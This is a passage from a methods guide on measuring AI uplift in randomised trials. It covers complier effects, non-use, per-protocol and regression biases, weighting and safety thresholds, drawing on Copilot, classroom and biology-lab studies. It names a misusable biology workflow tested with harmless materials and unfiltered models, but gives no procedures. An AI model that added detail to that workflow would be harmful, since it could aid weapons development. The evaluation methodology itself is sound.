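Angrist and Imbens showed in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (1995) that when a treatment varies in amount, as drug dosage, years of schooling and hours of exam preparation do, such a figure is a weighted average of the effects of each additional unit. A unit gets more weight when access leads more people to reach it. In the invented trial, all 120 users sent a first message but only 60 sent a twentieth, so the first message gets twice the weight of the twentieth.

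The average effect per message can hide large differences between early and later messages. Suppose each of the first five messages raised the chance of success by 4 points and later messages added nothing. Every user would gain 20 points, as in the example. The first five messages make up a quarter of all messages sent, so the calculation correctly gives an average of one point per message (a quarter of 4). But a user who sent 50 messages would still gain only 20 points, not the 50 that multiplying the average by 50 would give.

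The method also assumes that access never reduces anyone's use, and it still requires the exclusion restriction. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of this work, notes that Angrist and Imbens also covered the case where a researcher wrongly treats a treatment that varies in amount as yes or no. The problem with usage thresholds has therefore been in the literature for three decades, but AI studies still use them.

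### How non-use increases the size of a study

Participants who don't use the model dilute the effect of access, so the number of people needed to detect that effect is proportional to one over the square of the share who do use it. If 60% use the model, a study needs 1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people as it would if everyone used it. At 30%, it needs about 11 times as many.

The next table assumes that the model adds 10 points to each user's score, that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

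| Share who use the model | Effect of access | People needed in each arm | Compared with full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 63 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 points | 175 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 3 points | 698 | 11 times |
| 14.2% | 1.4 points | about 3,100 | 50 times |

When people in the comparison arm also use AI, the relevant share is the difference in use between the arms. If 60% use it in the treatment arm and 10% in the comparison arm, the study needs four times as many people as it would if everyone in the treatment arm and no one in the comparison arm used it.

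The rule is approximate because never-users can also change how much results vary. In the 400-person trial, they rarely succeed in either arm, so they add little noise. Detecting the effect would take about 216 people per arm at 60% use and about 90 if all participants were like the compliers, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2.8.

Calculating the complier effect doesn't reduce the required sample, because dividing by the share of users increases the estimate and its error by the same factor. Researchers who expect low use can encourage it with reminders or training. Raising the share of users from 30% to 60% cuts the required sample by three quarters if the added users gain as much as the others. They may not, since people who needed persuading may have had less to gain.

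### Take-up and both estimates in real trials

Papers on several large experiments report both estimates. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as software developers type. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues) studied a chatbot offered to students in an online programming course run by a team at Stanford University.

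| Trial and outcome | Take-up | Effect of access | Effect among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at Microsoft, first 29 weeks: completed code changes | 44% by the end | +3.9% (−3.6 to 11.4) | +22.2% (−21.0 to 65.4) |
| Developers at Accenture, first 21 weeks: completed code changes | 62% by the end | +9.4% (−9.5 to 28.3) | +18.7% (−18.5 to 55.8) |
| Office workers at 56 firms: weekly hours on email | Over 90% at least once | −1.29 (−1.66 to −0.92) | −3.56 (−4.42 to −2.70), regular users |
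| Stanford course: exam score in points | 14.2% | +0.67 (−0.37 to 1.72) | +6.86 (0.30 to 14.13) |

The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, except those for the Stanford course, which are 90%. All of these trials used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are useful for their methods but provide little evidence of how much today's models help.

### Three experiments with GitHub Copilot

Cui and colleagues analysed experiments that companies had run for their own business decisions. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. The consulting firm Accenture gave it to 61% of 320 developers in July 2023. An anonymous manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers to use it in autumn 2023 but randomised the invitation dates, so some teams got access up to six weeks before others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed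 changes to shared code), a rough unit of finished work.

Developers were slow to adopt the tool. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5% within another two weeks. In April, Microsoft had to end the experiment early because developers in the comparison arm were asking for Copilot.

For Microsoft, Cui and colleagues report a 3.9% effect of access and a 22% effect among those who used the tool, which implies a divisor of about 18%. Dividing by the final take-up of 44% would give only about 9%. The divisor is lower than 44% because most developers signed up near the end, so on average over the 29 weeks far fewer had started using the tool. When use changes during a study, the divisor has to cover the same period as the results.

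Each Microsoft estimate is almost exactly as large as its standard error, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Dividing made the small estimate large, but its standard error grew in about the same proportion.

Cui and colleagues prefer an estimate of a 26% increase in pull requests among users, with a standard error of 10.3 points, or a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. It combines all three companies and includes weeks after the comparison arms gained access. Weeks with a larger gap in adoption between the arms get more weight, so at Microsoft, March 2023 counts far more than the first months, when adoption was slow. This weighting makes better use of the data, but if Copilot's usefulness changed over time, the estimate mainly describes its effect in the weeks when the gap was wide.

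The separate estimates from this method are 27% at Microsoft (standard error 13 points), 18% at Accenture (19 points) and 54% at the manufacturer (43 points). Only Microsoft's is statistically significant. Accenture also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs removed 42% of the developers in it. Cui and colleagues had incomplete records of use for that experiment and estimate an effect of −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%, which is still significant.

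A developer counted as a user from the first time they used Copilot, even if they later gave it up. This avoids the threshold error, but the estimate then measures the effect of starting to use Copilot, including for people who soon stopped. It probably understates the effect of steady use on those who continued.

How a company promotes a tool also affects who the compliers are. Microsoft sent emails, while Accenture provided training and asked managers to encourage their teams. In the appendix to the published version, Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers may have adopted Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, whereas Microsoft developers were freer to decide based on whether they expected to benefit. The complier effect could then be higher at Microsoft even if Copilot were equally useful at both firms. Pressure from managers might also have changed how Accenture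 developers worked whether or not they used Copilot, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

Cui and colleagues caution managers against using low early adoption to forecast later use. By January 2024, 76% of Microsoft's original AI arm and 64% of the comparison arm had adopted Copilot.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 56 firms

Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, followed more than 6,000 workers for about six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm randomly chose which of its volunteers received a Copilot licence, and those workers could use it as they liked. Software logs recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not how good their work was.

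Among workers with a licence, 6% never used the tool and 2% used it every week. The average worker used it in 45% of weeks, and firms' averages ranged from 21% to 75%.

Access to Copilot reduced time on email by 1.29 hours a week (standard error 0.19), from an average of 11.65. To estimate the effect of use, Dillon and colleagues counted as users only people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and found a saving of 3.56 hours a week (standard error 0.44).

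The second figure is vulnerable to the threshold error. It implies that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56). More than half of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once but fell short of the threshold, and the calculation assumes that they saved no time. Counting everyone who ever used Copilot would raise the divisor to at least 0.9, before allowing for use in the comparison arm, and reduce the saving to about 1.4 hours per user.

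The 1.4-hour figure averages regular users with people who opened Copilot only once, while the 3.56-hour figure attributes all the time saved to regular users. If occasional users also saved some time, but less than regular users did, then regular users saved somewhere between 1.4 and 3.56 hours.

The estimate for regular users can depend on how they are defined. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2025, set the threshold at 42% of weeks, the median, and reported a saving of nearly 3 hours for regular users and 1.4 hours for everyone with access. In the later version, the effect of access is slightly smaller, but the effect for regular users is about half an hour larger. The later version's stricter threshold probably explains much of that increase, although other parts of the analysis may also have changed.

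Some workers in the comparison arm obtained Copilot licences, and others may have used ChatGPT. The estimates account for the licences but not for other chatbots, so they measure what Copilot added to any other AI tools workers already had.

Interference was probably limited, because the typical participant had no close colleagues with Copilot. Dillon et al. also found no significant difference in email savings between workers with more such colleagues and workers with fewer. But even in the group with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had licences. The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached both arms equally, such as clearer emails from a colleague who used Copilot.

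### A chatbot in the Stanford programming course

In the Stanford trial, take-up was low and the offer itself changed behaviour. In 2023, Nie and colleagues randomly assigned 5,831 students in a free introductory course, with 60% given access to GPT-4 through the course website. These students received an email about the chatbot and saw a button for it on their home page. Nine days later, the course invited everyone to take an optional exam. By then, 510 of the 3,581 students with access (14.2%) had used the chatbot.

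The offer reduced engagement. Of the students with access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9). Students with access were also less likely to complete the following week's homework, by a similar amount. Before the offer, the two groups had completed homework at similar rates.

Much of this decline seems to have come from students who never opened the chatbot. In the AI arm, 62.4% of users took the exam, compared with 41.1% of non-users. If the offer had no effect on non-users, 41.1% of similar students in the comparison arm would also have taken the exam. To bring that arm's overall rate to 48.4%, about 92% of its other students, those who would have used the chatbot if offered it, would have had to take the exam. The chatbot would then have cut participation among its users by 30 points in nine days, which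 is hard to believe. If using the chatbot instead had no effect on participation, the offer lowered participation among non-users by about 5 points, from 46% to 41%.

The exclusion restriction therefore almost certainly fails for taking the exam. Nie and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for exam scores, and they found that students who ignored the chatbot scored about the same as the comparison arm. But this compares only part of the AI arm with the whole comparison arm, and it doesn't show how students who skipped the exam would have scored.

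Those missing students could explain the entire gain in scores. Among students who took the exam, those with access averaged 87.0 points and those without averaged 86.1. The participation figures suggest that the offer discouraged about one in eleven of the students who would otherwise have taken the exam. If those students would have scored 10 points below the rest, their absence would raise the average by 0.9 points without anyone learning more. Dividing by the share of users would turn this into an apparent gain of more than 4 points for people who used the chatbot.

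Nie and colleagues try to correct for this by using a machine-learning model to estimate the missing scores from each student's recorded traits. This works only if students with the same recorded traits are equally likely to take the exam whatever they would have scored. With the estimated scores, access adds 0.67 points and use adds 6.86. Dividing 0.67 by 14.2% gives about 4.7, so the 6.86 figure also depends on how the researchers built their estimate. That figure is not statistically significant after correction for the 15 tests they ran. The result is compatible with the chatbot being useful, but it is weak evidence that it is.

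Nobody knows why the offer put students off. Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made programming jobs seem less secure, or that students who distrusted AI disliked seeing it in a course built around human teachers. Students may also have gone to ChatGPT directly and found they no longer needed the course. If so, some recorded non-users were heavy users of another chatbot, and the 14.2% figure understates how many students the offer led to use AI.

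Researchers running a similar trial could reduce these problems by making the exam compulsory or by paying students in both arms to take it. Emailing the comparison arm about another optional resource would also make the arms more alike, but it would not stop students from reacting to the mention of AI.

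## Excluding low users or adjusting for how much people used the model

Excluding people who ignored the model leaves a group that was not selected at random, because participants decide whether to use the model after they are assigned to an arm. If a researcher drops 80 of the 200 people in the AI arm because they never tried the model, the comparison arm has no group that matches the remaining 120.

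### Three comparisons that go wrong

The invented trial with 400 people is a good test because we know the true effect, a gain of 20 points among compliers. The researcher saw 60 successes among the 120 users, 8 among the 80 non-users and 44 among the 200 people in the comparison arm.

Three simple comparisons all overstate the gain among users:

- Dropping the non-users from the AI arm, a crude per-protocol analysis, gives 50% − 22% = 28 points.
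- An as-treated analysis compares the 120 users with all 280 people who did not use AI, whichever arm they were in. Of those 280, 52 succeeded (about 19%), so the difference is about 31 points.
- Comparing users with non-users inside the AI arm gives 50% − 10% = 40 points.

Without AI, the compliers would have succeeded 30% of the time, 20 points more often than the never-users. Each comparison overstates the model's true effect by that 20-point gap multiplied by the share of never-users in the group that the users are compared with. That share is 40% in the comparison arm, which adds 8 points; 57% among the as-treated non-users, which adds about 11; and 100% among the non-users in the AI arm, which adds 20.

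Excluding never-users from both arms would solve the problem, but researchers can't tell which people in the comparison arm would never have used a model, because nobody there had one.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the people who ignore the model are experienced and succeed half the time, while those who use it are novices who succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it.

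| | Never-users are weaker | Never-users are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Never-users' success rate | 10% | 50% |
| Compliers' success rate without AI | 30% | 10% |
| Compliers' success rate with AI | 50% | 30% |
| True effect of access | 12 points | 12 points |
| True effect among compliers | 20 points | 20 points |
| Non-users dropped from the AI arm | 28 points | 4 points |
| As-treated comparison | 31 points | −3 points |
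| Users against non-users in the AI arm | 40 points | −20 points |

The model is equally useful in both columns, yet the last row makes it seem to help participants greatly in one and seriously hinder them in the other. Researchers therefore can't treat such figures as an upper or lower limit on uplift unless they know how users differ from non-users. The right-hand column is more worrying for a safety test, because if experienced participants tend to ignore the model, dropping them makes a helpful model look almost useless.

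### Adding use to a regression

Researchers often use regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They might include both the assigned arm and whether each person used the model, hoping to separate the effect of access from the effect of use.

In the original version of the invented trial, this regression gives coefficients of +40 points for use and −12 for access. The +40 comes from the same flawed comparison of users with non-users inside the AI arm. The −12 comes from comparing the non-users in the AI arm, who are all never-users, with the whole comparison arm, which is mostly compliers. Taken literally, the −12 means that having access without using the model makes people worse at the task. In the version with stronger never-users, the same regression gives −20 for use and +24 for access.

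Counting messages instead of recording whether participants used the model doesn't help, because participants also chose how many messages to send. Holding use constant also removes much of the effect the researcher set out to measure, because the model affects participants' results through their use of it.

Researchers can safely adjust for traits recorded before assignment, such as a pretest score or a measure of AI experience, because the assignment cannot have changed them. Adding these traits to the regression often makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the effect of having access to the model, not of using it.

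### Heart patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, provides the best-known evidence that people who follow a treatment differ from those who don't. It assigned 1,103 men to clofibrate, a drug that alters fats in the blood, and 2,789 to a placebo. Five-year mortality was nearly the same, at 20.0% with clofibrate and 20.9% with the placebo.

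In 1980 the project's researchers compared men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules with men who had taken fewer. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reproduce the results:

| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% | Took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap in deaths between men who took their capsules properly and men who didn't is even wider for the placebo than for clofibrate. The placebo cannot have prevented those deaths, so the men who took their capsules must have differed in other ways. An analyst who saw only the clofibrate row might mistake the effect of those differences for a large benefit from the drug. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, smoking and medical history, but the gap in the placebo arm shrank only from 13.1 to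 9.4 percentage points.

Other trials have found much the same. In each arm of an aspirin trial described in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009), about 22% of patients with low adherence died, compared with 6.1% of good adherers on aspirin and 5.1% of those on placebo. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, one study linked taking a placebo faithfully to fewer car and workplace accidents. Taking the pills seems to be partly a sign of a careful or healthy person, though studies found no link between adherence and some outcomes, such as wrist fractures.

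People in the comparison arm of an uplift experiment have no dummy chatbot, so researchers cannot tell from their records who would have used a real one diligently. The experiment therefore has an equivalent of the clofibrate row but not of the placebo row, and researchers cannot separate the model's benefit from the users' own qualities.

Screening people beforehand did not prevent low adherence in the Coronary Drug Project. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that men could join only if they had taken at least 80% of their placebo capsules during a two-month trial period, yet about a third of each arm later fell below that level. Likewise, some people whom researchers recruit because they already use AI will probably not use the model.

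Part of the gap came from how the project kept its records. The 1980 analysis counted a missed visit as taking no capsules, and Murray and Hernán found that men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of the others. Illness could therefore make a man look like a non-adherer. Usage logs can create the same problem. Someone who quits an eight-week study in week two has few messages and no finished work, which looks like evidence that using the model less leads to failure.

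### Which people choose to use AI

The kinds of people who choose to use AI vary between studies. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital offered patients a free chatbot before their consultation, and patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the chatbot's effect with the effects of these differences.

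*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied university students who had access to a chatbot while learning to write mathematical proofs. Among students with the same score on an earlier exam, those who rated their own ability one point higher sent 39% fewer messages. Every 100 extra messages went with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam, after adjusting for confidence and the earlier score. The chatbot may have weakened students' learning, or students who were struggling with the new material may have asked more questions. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not randomise use.

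Randomising access does not remove selection bias from comparisons within the AI arm. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of participants with an assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, 27% asked for hints or clarification and 12% said they did not use it. Those who asked for answers did worst on a later test without AI, and scored lower than on their own pretest. The pretest makes it less likely that they were simply weaker from the start, but they may have been losing interest in the task, which could have led them both to ask for answers and to give up later. The paper says these results are not necessarily causal.

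People who would otherwise do badly may also be the most eager to use AI. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied consumer complaints to a US government agency about financial firms. After the release of ChatGPT, consumers won some form of relief in 49.3% of cases where a detector rated the complaint as almost certainly AI-written, and in 39.9% of cases where it rated the complaint as human-written.

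To account for selection, Shin and colleagues predicted AI use from the share of homes in each consumer's neighbourhood with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. This is like using random assignment to estimate the complier effect, except that people were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods. The estimated effect was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Among consumers with similar recorded characteristics, those less likely to win relief on their own were more likely to use AI, according to the statistical model.

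That pattern alone would make the raw gap smaller than the true effect, yet the raw gap is larger. Recorded differences, such as the type of complaint and the wealth of the neighbourhood, must therefore have helped the AI users more than the hidden differences hurt them. Adjusting for only some of these factors could give an estimate further from the truth than adjusting for none.

The evidence of hidden selection is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. A ten-point rise in internet access raised the odds of AI use by only about 9%, and a ten-point rise in the share speaking another language raised them by about 3%. With such weak predictors, an ordinary calculation would leave an uncertainty of tens of points, so the precision probably comes largely from the form of the statistical model. One check supports the analysis, since neither neighbourhood feature predicted relief in 624,588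 complaints from before ChatGPT existed. Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which people rated complaints as more deserving of compensation after ChatGPT had edited them. These experiments suggest that AI editing helps, but they don't show who chooses to use it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a useful biology test of these ideas because its results include an analysis of everyone, a per-protocol analysis and a comparison of heavier and lighter users. The researchers assigned 77 novices to an AI arm and 76 to a comparison arm with only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without human guidance and with harmless materials on five tasks that together represented a workflow that could be misused.

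Participants in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which 4 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 in the comparison arm (6.6%) did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

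The trial was too small for such a hard workflow. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the comparison arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. After seeing the results, the researchers built a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

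### What the per-protocol analysis screened

Hong and colleagues also report results for a per-protocol group of 128 people, 64 in each arm.

| Outcome | Difference, everyone | Difference, per-protocol group |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | −1.6 points (−11.5 to 8.2) |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 3.1 points (−10.1 to 16.3) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) |
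| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | −3.1 points (−17.0 to 10.9) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 6.3 points (−7.0 to 19.4) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 4.7 points (−6.3 to 15.9) |

Only the cell-culture result changes much. Its P value falls from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks. A two-sided test in the per-protocol group would give a P value of about 0.05.

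The rule mainly screened for attendance, so the larger figure doesn't measure the gain among people who really used the model. To qualify, participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeed at all five tasks, and to have at least one recorded interaction with the resources their arm provided. Even in the AI arm, a single web search met the interaction requirement. The analysis could therefore include someone who came every day but hardly used a model, and exclude someone who used models heavily for five weeks and then left.

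The rule removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the comparison arm. Only 2 of those removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so removing these groups raised both success rates and widened the difference between the arms by 3.6 points.

The similar numbers are reassuring, but they don't prove that the remaining groups were alike. A struggling participant might have stayed because having a model gave them hope, while a similar participant without one gave up. The rule also let people qualify by succeeding at all five tasks, which selects them by their results. This seems to have made no difference here, since all 128 met the attendance requirement, but researchers should avoid including people on that basis.

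Non-use can't have diluted the trial's results much. Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. If the other 75 all used a model at least once, 97% of the arm were users, and dividing the 13.6-point cell-culture difference by 0.97 gives 14 points. Four people in the comparison arm admitted occasional AI use, and allowing for them raises the figure to about 15 points. This calculation does not correct for light use.

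### Did people who used the models more do better?

Participants' use ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. The true share may be lower because the count omits images sent to Anthropic's Claude models, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens.

Within the AI arm, Hong and colleagues looked for a link between average tokens per session and success at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For images it was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). They write that participants who used the models more did not perform better, and that this argues against a simple dose-response relationship.

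The data are too imprecise to support that inference. About 69% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture. From that rate, one standard deviation of extra use would raise the chance of success to about 75% if the odds ratio were 1.39. At the ends of the interval, the chance would be 61% or 86%. The data are therefore consistent with heavier use being harmful, having no effect or helping a lot. The analysis could have reliably detected only an odds ratio of about 2.6 or more.

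The observed odds ratio of 1.39 per standard deviation of use is about what a simple dose-response relationship would predict. Access multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. Suppose that this whole gain came from use and that each extra token raised the log odds of success by the same amount. The expected odds ratio per standard deviation would then be about 1.3 if the standard deviation was half the average amount of use, and about 1.8 if it equalled the average.

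That agreement does not prove that more use helped, because participants chose how much to use the models. People who struggle may ask more questions. Suppose that without AI, quick learners would succeed 60% of the time and strugglers 40%. With AI, quick learners send 10 prompts a day, strugglers send 30, and each daily prompt raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Both groups then succeed 70% of the time, so a chart of success against use would be flat even though every prompt helped. The chart could also slope upwards even though the models did nothing, if the most determined participants used them most and succeeded more often.

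The measure of use also fits the outcome poorly. Tokens per session cover all five tasks and the whole study, so they include questions about other tasks and questions that participants asked after they had succeeded at cell culture.

Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants gained from four hours of training. This may well be true, but the lack of a link between use and success is weak evidence for it. The models also often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better prompting might have fixed some of the wrong answers, but it would not have replaced watching someone do the work.

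To find out whether more use helps, researchers would have to randomise the amount. They could, for example, allow some participants 5 prompts a session, others 20 and others as many as they liked. They would count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who didn't use up their allowance.

### Weighting users by measured traits

Researchers can sometimes correct for selection if they have recorded what made people use the model. One method is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to users who resemble the people who tended not to use the model.

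Suppose everyone in the original invented trial took a short pretest before assignment, and 110 people in each arm passed it.

| | Passed the pretest | Failed the pretest |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm, users | 54 of 90 succeeded (60%) | 6 of 30 succeeded (20%) |
| AI arm, non-users | 8 of 20 succeeded (40%) | 0 of 60 succeeded (0%) |
| Comparison arm | 44 of 110 succeeded (40%) | 0 of 90 succeeded (0%) |

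People who passed were more likely to use the model and more likely to succeed without it, so dropping the non-users gave an estimate of 28 points. Weighting makes the users resemble the whole arm. The 90 users who passed represent all 110 people who passed, so each counts as about 1.2, and the 30 users who failed represent all 90 people who failed, so each counts as 3. The weighted group has 66 successes among those who passed and 18 among those who failed, or 84 out of 200 (42%). Subtracting the comparison arm's 22% gives the correct 20 points.

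The correction works here because the pretest explains the whole difference between users and non-users. If unmeasured motivation also affected both use and success, some of the error would remain. The correction also requires some users among every kind of participant. If all 90 people who failed the pretest had ignored the model, the researcher would have no users from that group to give extra weight to.

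The weighted figure also measures something different from the complier effect. It estimates the average gain if everybody used the model the way similar people chose to. The two match in this example only because everyone would gain 20 points.

Researchers running studies that last for weeks need records from the whole period. Someone whose work fails in week three may use the model more in week four. But their progress in week three may also reflect help from the model in weeks one and two, so adjusting for that progress in an ordinary regression would remove some of the model's earlier benefit from the estimate. Weighting participants week by week avoids this problem, but only if researchers have recorded everything that affected both use and success.

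Murray and Hernán tried this on the placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project, where taking the pills regularly should have had almost no effect on mortality. They first changed how the analysis treated missed visits and adjusted for 39 starting characteristics, which left a mortality gap of 7.0 percentage points between participants who took the placebo regularly and those who didn't. Weighting by events after randomisation, such as new heart symptoms and changes in medication, reduced the gap to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0).

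A second analysis by Murray and Hernán (2018), *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, followed the timing of deaths more closely. The gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points depending on the method, and the main estimate was almost exactly zero. But its interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2, so it does not rule out the 9.4-point gap from 1980.

These results weaken the old belief, defended in the James Lind Library commentary, that nobody can adjust for adherence, but they don't make adjustment routine. When Murray and Hernán kept the 1980 rule for missed visits, the gap was still 7.6 points after weighting, so the result depended on how they filled in missing records. They also knew roughly what answer to expect, which an uplift researcher does not. The project measured dozens of characteristics at the start and most of them again during the trial, and few uplift studies collect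 comparable data.

Murray and Hernán still want more than the intention-to-treat effect, especially in trials that look for harm, where dilution can make that effect misleading. They also warn against relying on the complier effect for treatments that people must keep up over time, especially when participants know which treatment they are getting and can obtain it in any arm. Many uplift studies meet these conditions.

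Researchers who use weighting can adapt the placebo check. They can leave out of the weights a measure that the model could not have changed, such as a second pretest taken before assignment, and compare the groups on it. If the weighted users still outscore the comparison arm on that test, the weights have not made the groups alike. If the scores match, a hidden difference is less likely but still possible.

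### Principal stratification

Principal stratification extends the grouping behind the complier effect by dividing participants more finely, for example into those who would use the model heavily, lightly or never if they had access. Random assignment doesn't affect which group a person belongs to, so comparing members of the same group across arms is fair.

Would-be heavy users are hard to identify in the comparison arm. Suppose, as before, that 60 of the invented trial's users were heavy users and 60 were light users, and that half of each group succeeded. The comparison arm should contain about 120 people of these two kinds, with 36 successes among them, but the data don't show how many of those successes came from each kind.

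At one extreme, all 36 successes came from the would-be heavy users, who would then have succeeded 60% of the time without AI and lost 10 percentage points by using it. At the other, none came from them, and heavy users gained 50 points. If the model harmed neither group on average, heavy users gained between 0 and 40 points. The earlier calculation, which counted light users as non-users, gave the top of this range, 40 points. That figure is correct only if light users gained nothing.

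To get a single figure, researchers usually predict who would have been a heavy user from traits recorded before assignment. They then assume that, among people with the same traits, would-be heavy and would-be light users would have done equally well without AI. This is much like the assumption behind weighting, and it fails for the same reason if an unmeasured trait, such as determination, affects both use and success. Researchers can instead assume that the scores in each group follow a particular distribution, but the estimate can then depend heavily on that choice, which they may not be able to confirm from the data. When the traits predict use poorly, it is better to report the range.

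### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result under different violations of an assumption. It shows how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion, but not which violation is real.

In the invented trial, the researcher can relax the exclusion restriction by assuming that access also changed everyone's chance of success by some amount through a route other than use. The researcher then subtracts that amount from the 12-point effect of access before dividing by 0.6.

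| Change caused by access without use | Complier effect |
|---|---|
| −3 points | 25 points |
| None | 20 points |
| +3 points | 15 points |
| +6 points | 10 points |
| +12 points | 0 points |

Access would have to add 12 points by some other route to explain the whole result. Judging whether that is plausible requires evidence from outside the calculation. In the laboratory trial, both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so a large effect on motivation is less likely. The lower rows would be more plausible in a study where people in the comparison arm complained and gave up early.

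The same approach works for weighting. If the weighted users would have scored 5 points higher than the comparison arm even without AI, the 20-point estimate falls to 15. Researchers can choose a realistic size for this hidden advantage by leaving out each measured trait in turn and seeing how far the estimate moves. If leaving out the pretest moves it by 8 points, an unmeasured trait as important as the pretest could plausibly move it by as much.

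As with the definition of a user, researchers should choose the range of violations before they see the results, ideally with help from people who know the task but have no stake in what the study finds.

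## Reporting the result and using it in a safety decision

Suppose a developer runs the invented trial with 400 people to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, and sets the alarm level at 15 percentage points of uplift. Access to the model raises the success rate by 12 points, which is below the alarm level. The same participants' scores give a gain of 20 points among compliers, which is above it, so whether the model passes depends on which figure the developer uses.

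### What the alarm level applies to

The two estimates lead to opposite decisions only because the developer never said which effect the 15-point threshold applies to. In this trial, 60% of the AI arm used the model, so an access effect of 15 points corresponds to a complier effect of 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 points, and a complier effect of 15 points corresponds to an access effect of 15 × 0.6 = 9 points. Once the developer specifies the effect, both estimates lead to the same decision, provided each is compared with the threshold for its own effect.

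| Alarm level | Access effect (12 points) | Complier effect (20 points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points for access | Below 15 | Below 25 | Release |
| 15 points among compliers | Above 9 | Above 15 | Add safeguards |

A developer should fix the effect and the alarm level together before the trial, because if it chooses the effect after seeing the results, it can get whichever decision it prefers. The effect should match the reason for the alarm level. For example, if analysts concluded that a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of success would be unacceptable for a person who uses the model, the developer should compare the alarm level with the effect among users.

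Sampling error makes the decision harder. The 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 21 points for the access effect and about 6 to 34 points for the complier effect. Both intervals include the alarm level of 15 points, so the trial can't show that either effect is below it. If the access effect really is about 12 points, the trial would need about 1,700 people in each arm, instead of 200, to bring the top of that interval down to 15.

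A developer that can't afford such a trial can add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous effect. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

### Ordinary users and determined misusers

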